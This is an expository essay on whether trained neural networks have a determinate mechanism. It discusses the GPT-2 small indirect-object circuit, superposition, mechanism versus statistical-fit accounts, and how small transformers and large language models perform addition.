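# Do neural networks have a determinate mechanism? What an explanation of a trained model refers to

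## What is fixed in a trained network and what is disputed

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. After that, the weights stay the same for every input. To run the network on an input, a computer multiplies and adds numbers in a series of layers. Each layer produces intermediate values, called activations, which vary with the input and feed into the next layer.

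Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that an experimenter can record every weight and every activation, and that the obstacle to a theory is "not opacity, but complexity". Anyone who has the weights of a language model can give it a sentence and recompute the score it assigns to each possible next word. Yet researchers disagree about whether there is a fact of the matter about how the model does a task at the level above the arithmetic, where one might hope to find parts with identifiable functions.

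Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such parts. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. They repeat Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where an engineer has only machine instructions and works back to a readable procedure. But nobody wrote source code for a trained network, as someone did for the compiled program, and it is an open question whether the network's weights contain a readable procedure to recover.

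Some researchers think a trained network has a determinate mechanism, and treat features and circuits (both explained below) as stable parts of the network. Others think a network encodes many regularities that change with the data, prompt, context and model scale, so an explanation partly reflects the sample and method used to produce it.

### The basic vocabulary

An English speaker would complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. This task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used it to study GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task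 Failure Off the Activations* (2026), using another measure, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The behaviour to be explained therefore depends somewhat on what researchers choose to measure.

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token that each layer updates by addition. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much to "attend" to each earlier token and copies information from those tokens in proportion. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each token's numbers separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

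A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this name has appeared before". Features often don't each have their own neuron (a single unit in a layer), although that would be the simplest arrangement. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Because of them, researchers usually look for features among directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's neurons.

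Directions may also explain the mixed, or polysemantic, neurons. A layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network could use these to store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. The features would interfere little as long as overlapping ones rarely occurred together. Olah and colleagues thought they saw superposition in InceptionV1, where one layer contains a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

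How would anyone find out what an activation is for? One method is probing: train a small classifier to read some property off the activations. Suppose a probe can tell, from the activations at the second "John", that the name is a repeat. The information is then present at that point, but later layers may make no use of it. To show use, one has to interfere. Ablation removes a component by overwriting its output with zero or with an average. Activation patching overwrites the output with the value the component had on a different input. If *M* is a measure of the model's output, the effect of a component *S* on an input *x* is

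*M*(model run on *x*) − *M*(model run on *x*, with the activation of *S* replaced).

For IOI, *M* is usually the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

An ablation measures what a component contributes relative to whatever replaces its output. Wang and colleagues found that replacing outputs with zeros gave noisy results, because later parts of the network may rely on a component's usual output level. They instead used the component's average output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice, because this is true of every such sentence.

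A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour when researchers neutralise everything else.

### The 2022 circuit for indirect object identification

A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a variant of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen connections.

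In this account, duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get the same information through an extra step. Previous token heads first record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before, and the induction heads then match the second "John" against that record. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass this information to the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John". The name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. They generally copy whichever name they attend to. When the researchers simulated full attention to a single name, each of the three name mover heads had that name among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

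The readable procedure does not match the heads perfectly. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the name "John" and its position, and the position has the larger effect, so "avoid the name in that place" describes the step better than "discard the repeated name". Two heads, the negative name movers, make the right answer less likely. The researchers guessed that this might limit the training loss from confident mistakes.

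When the researchers ablated all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads that do not normally move the name to the output did so instead, and the researchers added eight of them to the circuit as backup name movers. This makes it hard to judge a component's importance by the effect of removing it.

The circuit did well on faithfulness. The full model had an average logit difference of 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, which is the source of the often-repeated figure of 87%. Wang and colleagues also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The two behaved alike when the heads were a random selection or a whole class, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left them 3.09 apart, a gap almost as large as the entire effect. A smaller circuit,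 without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, so faithfulness alone was no reason to prefer the larger one. The account also covers only attention heads. The MLPs ran untouched throughout, and the model cannot do the task without those after the first layer.

### The claims of "Zoom In"

Searching for a trained network's mechanism presupposes that there is one to find. Much of the confidence that there is comes from *Zoom In*, an essay about image classifiers in which Olah and colleagues made three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, and that researchers can rigorously study and understand both. The third, now known as universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

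The view that circuits are stable objects of study comes from "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits", which presents its claims cautiously. The essay calls them "deliberately speculative" and compares them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. It also describes the research community as divided over whether meaningful features exist at all.

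The best evidence in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" concerned neurons that detect curves. Images that the researchers optimised to excite these neurons showed curves. When they rotated a curve, one detector stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. They identified a curve-detecting procedure in the weights, and when they set weights by hand to carry it out, the result closely mimicked the original neurons. They proposed a general test of understanding: someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when its weights are edited. For universality they had only what they called anecdotal evidence, chiefly that a couple of simple features appeared in several image classifiers.

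Olah and colleagues meant the claims both as statements about what networks are like and as advice on how to study them. Features might be the most useful unit for an investigator without being the only unit the network's structure supports. Only the factual reading bears on whether a mechanism is determinate, meaning that facts about the network settle it whatever the investigator's method, sample or purpose. The meaning of "circuit" has also changed since *Zoom In*, where the nodes of a circuit are features. In the IOI work, the nodes are whole attention heads, a coarser unit, as Wang and colleagues noted. Two circuits for one behaviour may therefore differ only because researchers defined the nodes at different levels.

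### Four questions in one

"Is there a determinate mechanism?" can mean several things, and a network may get a yes on one reading and a no on another.

One disputed question is whether a network's behaviour can be explained by something far shorter than the complete list of its multiplications and additions. That list is always correct, but it is as long as the computation itself. For IOI, there is a fair case that a shorter description exists. The circuit uses about 1% of the possible pairings of a head with a token position and recovers most of the effect, although the completeness test shows that it leaves something out.

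Two compact descriptions might pass the same tests but identify different parts of the network as responsible for its behavior. Barez and colleagues list among the field's open problems whether researchers should expect a unique mechanistic description or accept several valid ones.

The account of the 2022 circuit held only partly when the inputs changed. Since the circuit depends on detecting a repeated name, Wang and colleagues reasoned that repeating both names should confuse the model. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the passage, so that both names occurred twice before the model had to choose. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John instead of Mary had no such effect. This successful prediction supports the circuit. But on these passages the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary",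 which the account did not cover, so it was incomplete even for this small change to the original sentences. Later work has tested much more widely whether circuits still hold when the prompt changes.

*Does it hold across training runs, data and scale?* The same researchers took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, and again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output. But not all of these heads attended to the two names, which suggested more complex behaviour than in the smaller model. Systematic comparisons between separately trained networks came later.

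A toy case from Wang and colleagues shows how the answers can differ. A network contains two identical copies of a circuit, runs both on every input, and gives the correct answer if either copy does. This network has a compact description. If faithfulness is the only test, that description is not unique, because either copy alone reproduces the behaviour. The completeness test rules out naming just one copy, because the network can still do the task without that copy, while the explanation has nothing left once it is removed. The number of acceptable explanations therefore depends on the test, even though there is no doubt about what the network contains. The description also holds across inputs, since both copies always run. If a second network trained on the same data ends up with a different procedure, the description does not hold across training runs, but this changes nothing about the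 first network.

For this reason, a negative answer to the last question is less damaging than a negative answer to the others. Olah and colleagues made this point about universality, writing that if it failed, circuits research would survive but might have to concentrate on a handful of important models. Variation across inputs doesn't by itself rule out a determinate mechanism either, since an ordinary program with an "if" statement is determinate even though it does different things in different cases. But if an accurate account of how a network does IOI needed a separate clause for every template, every pair of names and every preceding paragraph, it would no longer be compact, and the answer to the first question would also change.

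## Mechanism and statistical regularity as two accounts of what a network learns

Training does not require a network to develop parts that a person could name. Some neuroscientists conclude that a trained network is best seen as a very good fit to its data. Some philosophers of science think researchers should instead study it as biologists study an organism, by finding out what its parts do. These views conflict less than they seem to, because every network has a mechanism under the usual definition of the term.

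### What counts as a mechanism

Biologists often explain something by describing how its parts work together, rather than by citing a general law. For example, they explain how the heart moves blood by describing chambers that contract and valves that close. The philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) gave an influential definition of such mechanisms. As Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* summarises it, a mechanism consists of entities, which are parts with properties such as location and structure, and activities, which are what the parts do to bring about change. Their organisation produces the behaviour, and the mechanism runs from set-up conditions to termination conditions.

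Rabiza applies this definition to image classifiers. The set-up conditions are the weights and an input image. The entities include neurons, layers and filters (small grids of weights), and the activities include sliding the filters across the image. The process terminates when the network produces a probability for each class of object. This description is correct, but it would fit a network with random weights equally well. The dispute is whether training creates further parts, above the level of neurons and filters, with roles that a person could describe. Rabiza agrees that single neurons usually make poor units of explanation.

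Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how researchers might find larger parts by breaking a behaviour into sub-tasks (decomposition), assigning each sub-task to a part of the network (localisation), and then trying to rebuild the behaviour from those parts (recomposition). Their main example is the curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1. It spans five layers and about 50,000 weights, but its description is short: edge filters feed into detectors for lines and rough curves, which feed into the curve detectors. The researchers who studied the circuit used artificial images to rule out the possibility that the curve detectors respond only to particular curved objects. The neurons responded to curves whatever their colour or fill.

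For Kästner and Crook, the parts worth finding are robust patterns that sustain a system's behaviour and also matter to what an investigator wants to know. The mechanism may still be determinate under this definition, since the answer can depend on the network alone once the investigator's interests have fixed the question. But two investigators with different interests could list different parts and both be right.

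The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation adds a test of whether a part has any effect. X causes Y if an intervention on X, one that could affect Y only through X, would change Y. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. For the same reason, researchers patch activations rather than rely on probes alone. Woodward also holds that causal relationships differ in how widely they hold. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it, but only up to a point. Likewise, a patching result that holds for one sentence template but not another is still a causal fact about the network, but with a narrow range.

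### Marr's three levels

Researchers on both sides often classify their claims using three levels of description for information-processing systems, which the vision scientist David Marr distinguished in 1982. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and what steps it takes. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

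For indirect object identification, the computational description might be "give the name that occurs once". Several algorithms would do this, such as counting how often each name occurs, or finding the repeated name and avoiding its position. The second is closer to what GPT-2 small seems to do. The attention heads and their weights belong to the implementation, if one treats the network's arithmetic as its hardware.

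People disagree mostly about whether a trained network has an algorithmic-level description that is both accurate and much shorter than the arithmetic it performs. Nobody disputes what the weights are, and people can usually agree on what task they want to explain.

### Networks as fits to data

The contrast between finding a mechanism and fitting a regularity is older than today's networks. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the data modelling culture assume that nature produces the data by a process of a certain form, such as a weighted sum of a few variables plus noise. They estimate the weights and read them as information about nature. Those in the algorithmic modelling culture treat nature's process as unknown and look for any function that predicts new data well. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first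 culture, and he argued that this approach often led them to questionable conclusions.

Very different models can fit the same data equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of 30. According to Breiman, many of the resulting regressions usually have errors within 1% of the best one, yet they lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of one event. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error.

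These were rival models of nature, however, not rival explanations of one trained network. The problem applies fully to the network only if researchers judge an explanation solely by how well it predicts outputs, as Breiman judged models of nature. But they can also change the network's parts and observe what happens.

Breiman also traced one case of unstable explanations to a correlation between variables. An earlier analysis had selected four of 19 variables as important for predicting which of 155 hepatitis patients survived. When two other statisticians drew 500 new samples from the same data and repeated a similar selection on each, none of the four was selected in more than 60% of them. Breiman found that two of the 19 variables were highly correlated and that either one alone carried nearly all the predictive information. Adding the second to a model that already used the first improved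 it little, so each was selected in some samples and not in others. Explanations of a network could vary for the same reason if it contains two parts that do the same job.

In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) apply a view like that of the algorithmic culture to brains and artificial networks. They argue that a network with very many weights can fit dense, varied examples directly, without modelling the process that produced them. The network then handles a new case by its closeness to old ones, which they call interpolation. They compare this fitting to natural selection, which fits organisms to their surroundings without a plan.

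To illustrate, they trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with *x* between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points in that range about as well as the sine formula. When they tested it on values from −15 to 15, it failed outside the training range, where the formula still works. They then trained the same network on points from a wider range, where most of the curve came from a random walk and followed no simple formula. It predicted new points on that curve accurately too.

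Hasson and colleagues allow that the first network might contain something like a sine function, but they regard it as a by-product of the data. They write that an interpretable rule in a network is probably more a property of its training set than of the network. They also doubt that Marr's distinction between hardware and software suits networks, because a network's architecture and computation are so closely tied. They call networks "glass boxes" because, in their view, people already understand them through their architecture, learning rule and objective function (the quantity that training optimizes).

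The sine experiment is good evidence that a network can predict accurately within a range without the rule that generated the data, but it doesn't show whether the network had some other compact procedure for that range. The line between interpolation and extrapolation is also much clearer for a single number than for sentences, because it is hard to say what lies between two sentences. To say that a rule belongs to the data is to confuse where the rule came from with whether the network uses it. A network can use a rule it learned from data, just as a child can do long division after learning it from a teacher.

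Direct fit doesn't rule out features either. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* adopts the direct-fit view and also holds that, with enough data, a model's representations will approximate the objects and scenes behind its images.

### The argument from incompressibility

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a trained network may have no short explanation. They observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They have no doubt that people currently understand the code that trains networks far better than the trained networks, and they conjecture that the same is true of brains, whose rules of development and learning may be far easier to understand than what those rules produce.

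They start from the premise that a description gives meaningful understanding only if it is compact, though they add that this has been true so far and might not always be. The condition seems reasonable for a description of a whole system, but people can also understand a system in part. Kästner and Crook make this reply when they discuss GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. They argue that nobody needs to explain every weight and that patterns that recur throughout a network reduce its effective complexity.

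The next premise is that much of the world is incompressible. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No short rule generates these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. Tic-tac-toe is simpler, since three rules are enough for unbeatable play across its 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows a comparable list for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording think any short list would leave out rules that matter a great deal.

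They are probably right about the facts, but a system that stores many facts may use them in only a few ways. A dictionary has thousands of entries but one short method for looking up a word. How compressible a network is also depends on more than the world. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later starts to get new examples right. Measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall when this happens, although the task has not changed. The best-known cases involve tasks with a short underlying rule, such as arithmetic, so they are weak evidence about knowledge of balloons.

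Lillicrap and Kording infer that any description good enough to perform a complex task must be long. They report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 weights. They also report that people could not read the compressed versions. But failing to find a shorter description is only weak evidence that there isn't one. The number of weights is also a poor guide to the length of an explanation, as the curve circuit shows.

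Lillicrap and Kording proposed a test for descriptions of trained networks: a useful one would let engineers write a powerful network directly, without training it. Olah and colleagues did something like this for the same curve-detection circuit when they set its weights by hand. The result is promising, but it covers one small part of one image classifier.

A network might have a short description in the way that a gas does. A gas contains a vast number of atoms, but physicists can predict a lot about it from its temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording think the analogy fails for brains, because atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Some artificial networks do behave more like the gas. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015)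 describes a network of 5,000 units whose activity stays within six dimensions. This example shows that such a network is possible, but the network is linear and its connections force the result, so it doesn't show what training usually produces.

The last step in the argument is that people can understand the training recipe, because the architecture, learning rule and loss function fit on a few pages. But the complete recipe also includes the training data, which can take up more space than the network. According to Hasson and colleagues, the largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights and was trained on about 40 gigabytes of text. At four bytes per weight, the network takes up about 6 gigabytes. The weights are therefore a shorter complete description than the recipe with its data, though a person cannot follow it.

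Knowing the training recipe also leaves many questions about a particular network unanswered. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text, could mistake an apple for a phone if the apple had a label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook note that the mistake became easy to explain once researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. Those neurons would have been hard to discover from the training code.

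Despite these objections, Lillicrap and Kording have a good case that a full account of a capable network will contain much detail that no short rule can replace. Their argument doesn't establish how much of the network is stored detail and how much is procedure that many inputs share. Researchers have to examine the network's internals to find that out.

### Four ways to add two numbers

Four simple systems make the remaining disagreement clearer. Suppose each has to add two whole numbers between 0 and 99.

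A lookup table lists all 10,000 pairs of numbers with their sums. It has entities (the entries) and an activity (finding the matching entry), so it has a mechanism. The short description "it gives sums" fits its behaviour, but the table doesn't add. Changing the entry for 41 + 20 changes no other answer. A system whose outputs have a short description may therefore not contain a short procedure.

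A linear regression trained to add two numbers, *a* and *b*, predicts their sum as *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*. Given correct and varied examples, it learns *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 1 and *c* = 0. The result is both a standard statistical model and a complete mechanism for addition. Doubling *w*₁ increases every answer by exactly *a*. The model also works on numbers far outside its training range, so a model produced by statistical fitting can extrapolate.

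A nearest-neighbour classifier stores a set of examples and gives each new pair the answer of the closest stored pair. If it has stored 41 + 20 but not 41 + 21, it may answer 61 to both. If all its examples are in the original range, it can never give an answer above 198, even for 500 + 500. Its procedure can be stated in one sentence, but explaining a particular answer requires naming the stored example it came from. Removing that example affects only nearby questions. This system has a determinate mechanism, even though it is the closest of the four to the direct-fit picture. Hasson and colleagues mention nearest neighbours as a form of interpolation.

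A network trained to add numbers below 100 might learn to add the units, carry a one if necessary, and then add the tens. If researchers find an activation that represents the carry, switching it on during 41 + 20 should change the answer from 61 to 71. It should also add ten to each of the other sums that have no carry from the units, 5,500 in all. The network might still fail on three-digit numbers if it never learned to handle them, so failure outside the training range doesn't prove that a network has no rule.

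Each of these systems has a mechanism, and each reproduces the regularity in its examples at least roughly. The two accounts are therefore not strict opposites, since some mechanism always implements the statistical regularity in a trained network. Researchers still dispute whether a large network is more like the network that carries or more like the nearest-neighbour classifier, and on which tasks. It could well be a mixture, with stored facts and some shared procedures for using them.

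What an explanation refers to depends on whether the same parts matter across inputs. If a few parts do the same job on many inputs, researchers who start from different samples should find the same parts. If different parts matter for each group of similar inputs, researchers can still find parts that cause the behaviour on their own sample, but another sample will lead them to other parts. Their explanation would be true of the network but would also partly reflect their sample. This leaves open whether a summary of many such local effects could count as a real pattern in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's sense.

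### What each account predicts

None of these writers lists a full set of predictions, but their positions imply different experimental results. The strongest evidence against the mechanism account would be an intervention that works on the researchers' own prompts but fails on ordinary rewordings, even though the network performs the task equally well on both. One such failure might mean only that the researchers had missed a part, but repeated failures after serious attempts to repair the explanation would be much harder to dismiss. The statistical account would be hard to defend if researchers could write down a short procedure for a broad behaviour of a large model and use it to predict the model's answers, including its mistakes, on kinds of input they had not studied.

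Disagreement between methods is weaker evidence against the mechanism account. Redundancy can produce disagreement, as Breiman's hepatitis variables show, and it may also arise because researchers chose units of different sizes. It counts against the mechanism account only when nobody can trace it to a fact about the network. Close agreement between methods that rest on different assumptions would count against the statistical account, provided the methods also agreed on new samples.

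Comparisons between networks trained with different random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training) also need care. Kästner and Crook expect networks that perform complex tasks efficiently to converge on similar functional organisation. But the direct-fit view also gives reason to expect some similarity, because networks with the same training data fit the same structure in the world. Both accounts can therefore explain why two networks both represent curves. Matching circuits in networks with different data and architectures would be harder for the statistical account to explain. If circuits never recurred, the mechanism account would lose only its general claims about networks.

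| Question | Mechanism account | Statistical regularity account |
|---|---|---|
| How long is the shortest adequate explanation? | Much shorter than the list of weights, and it grows slowly as researchers include new kinds of input | It keeps growing with the range of inputs, towards the length of the weights |
| Do different methods agree? | They find the same parts, or researchers can trace the difference to redundancy or choice of units | They often find different parts, and the difference depends on the method's assumptions |
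| Is the explanation stable under resampling and rephrasing? | The same parts matter when the task stays the same | The parts that matter change with the examples and wording |
| Does it recur across random seeds and scale? | Similar circuits recur, at least for tasks that strongly constrain the solution | Networks represent similar properties where their data are similar, but their circuits vary |
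| Does an intervention found on some inputs work on new ones? | Yes, within a range that researchers can state in advance | Its effect becomes less predictable as inputs differ more from the original sample |

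## Whether networks learn compact procedures or collections of heuristics

If a network has learned a general procedure, a short description should be enough to predict what it does, but if it relies on thousands of narrow rules, the description has to list them. Researchers have examined this most closely for addition, where the correct rule is short and anyone can check the answers. One small network that learned only to add contains a procedure that takes a few lines to write down. Language models can add too, but researchers have given quite different accounts of how they do it, even when studying the same models.

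### Description length

The description length of a behaviour, *L*(*ε*), is the length of the shortest description that predicts the behaviour with an error of at most *ε*. It depends on *ε* because a description can usually be shorter if it is allowed more error. For example, "GPT-2 small gives more probability to the name that occurs once" is true of nearly all the indirect object sentences, but predicting that probability for each sentence would take a much longer description.

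A short description can predict a system's answers without matching how the system produces them, as with the lookup table for sums. A description of the mechanism must also predict what happens when someone changes part of the network.

The length of a description depends partly on what readers already know, since a formula that uses a cosine is short only for people who know what a cosine is. This matters little when one description is hundreds of times longer than another.

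### A network that adds on a circle

The strongest case for a compact procedure comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network eventually got nearly all the other pairs right. It has more than 226,000 weights, far more than the 12,769 entries in a complete table of answers.

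The network first turns each number into an angle. On a clock with *P* hours, the number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*P* and *k* is a whole number. The numbers go round the circle *k* times. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle.

To add two numbers, it combines their angles using two trigonometric identities:

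cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

The results are the coordinates of the point reached by turning through both angles. The attention and MLP layers together carry out the multiplications, at least approximately. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract *P* from large sums, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

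Finally, the network gives each possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

For any particular *c*, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants that the output weights can store, so this step needs only a weighted sum. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Since 113 is prime, this happens for only one *c* on the clock, which is the right answer.

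On an ordinary 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, each hour is 30°. To add 9 and 5, the network would turn them into 270° and 150°. The cosine and sine of 270° are 0 and −1, and those of 150° are about −0.87 and 0.5. The identities then give:

cosine of the sum = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sine of the sum = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point with these coordinates is at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of cos 0° = 1, while 1 and 3 each get cos 30°, or about 0.87. The answer 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

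The right answer scores highest, but its neighbours score almost as high. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* explains that the network deals with this problem by doing the addition on several circles at once. Suppose the 12-hour clock also has a circle with *k* = 5, where each hour is 150°. On this circle, 2 still scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. The scores from both circles add up to 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours, and 1 each for 12 and 4, the next-highest answers.

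Using several circles matters even more on a clock with 113 hours, where the right answer would score only about 0.0015 higher than its neighbours on a single circle with *k* = 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

This description is very short compared with the output it predicts. The network produces 113 scores for each of the 12,769 pairs, about 1.44 million in total. Nanda and colleagues found that a sum of five cosine waves, each with one adjustable coefficient, accounted for 95% of the variation in these scores.

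The researchers also tested the procedure by removing parts of it. The network's loss (the error that training minimises) rose considerably when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, but fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five. Ten directions in the MLP's activations carry the sine and cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. Most individual neurons also fitted the account, with 433 of the 512 MLP neurons closely following a simple single-frequency formula. Replacing their activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%.

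The falls in loss are good evidence that the network uses the five frequencies to compute its answers. They also mean that the description is slightly inaccurate, since a perfect description would make the same errors as the network. The part it leaves out seems to be mostly noise that makes the answers a little worse.

The network spent about the first 1,400 passes through its training data memorising the examples. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the circular procedure while its memorised answers were still in place, and it lost those answers only afterwards. Partway through, an accurate description would therefore have needed both the formula and a long list of examples. The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training and so favours solutions with smaller weights. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks did not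 go on to generalise in this way.

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case, because it has a short exact rule and the network had nothing else to learn. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the analysis to sums of more than two numbers, but describes a full understanding of how transformers do modular addition as still some way off. Other modular operations are harder to analyse exactly, according to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), because not all of them have a known algorithm of this kind. Even for modular addition, some networks have learned different solutions.

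### Addition in language models

Language models learn addition from text, along with everything else in their training data. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that such models add without a single general algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, which have 6 to 70 billion weights. Their prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", covered all four basic operations with numbers up to 300.

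Activation patching revealed a circuit for arithmetic in Llama3-8B. A few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operation together at the last token, where the later MLPs compute the answer. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations.

The researchers then examined the MLPs neuron by neuron. For each operation, they needed only about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 in total, to keep faithfulness high. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this raises the score of the right answer, 158, but also the scores of wrong answers nearby. Other neurons responded, for example, when one of the numbers was even or when the result had a particular digit in a particular place. Each neuron contributes a little, and together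 they usually give the right answer the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their matching program assigned 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

Switching off all the neurons labeled with one heuristic reduced accuracy on the prompts it should apply to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. The labels therefore capture something about what the neurons do. However, matches were easier to find because the labeling program could choose from several hundred ranges, remainders and digit patterns, and because it accepted a match when only 60% of the prompts that activated a neuron most strongly fitted the pattern.

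The account was less successful at explaining mistakes. The prompts Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, although the researchers had suspected that the model might fail when too few heuristics applied. On the prompts it got wrong, these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. Predicting the model's mistakes therefore requires knowing how strongly each neuron contributes, as well as which heuristics the model uses.

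Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion after studying how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activations for a number lie roughly on a helix, which combines a straight line that tracks the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the circle with period 2 tracks whether the number is even. The helix uses nine values for each number, one for the line and two for each circle.

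To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its activation for the first number with the corresponding activation from another sum. At the best layer, this raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.34. Using the helix's approximation of that activation instead raised the score by 7.21, or 86% as much, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted after shuffling the numbers had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

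In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, attention heads in GPT-J copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn this into an answer. This resembles the procedure for modular addition, but they could not isolate the step where the model would multiply sines and cosines. Their evidence for the helix is stronger than their evidence for trigonometry, because the MLPs might compute the sum's helix in some other way.

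The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, perhaps because that model also uses other methods. A general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions did better than GPT-J's helix for a number on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. The researchers' analysis clearly showed the component with period 2 when it covered 360 numbers but not when it covered 361, although their later interventions suggested that GPT-J does use this component.

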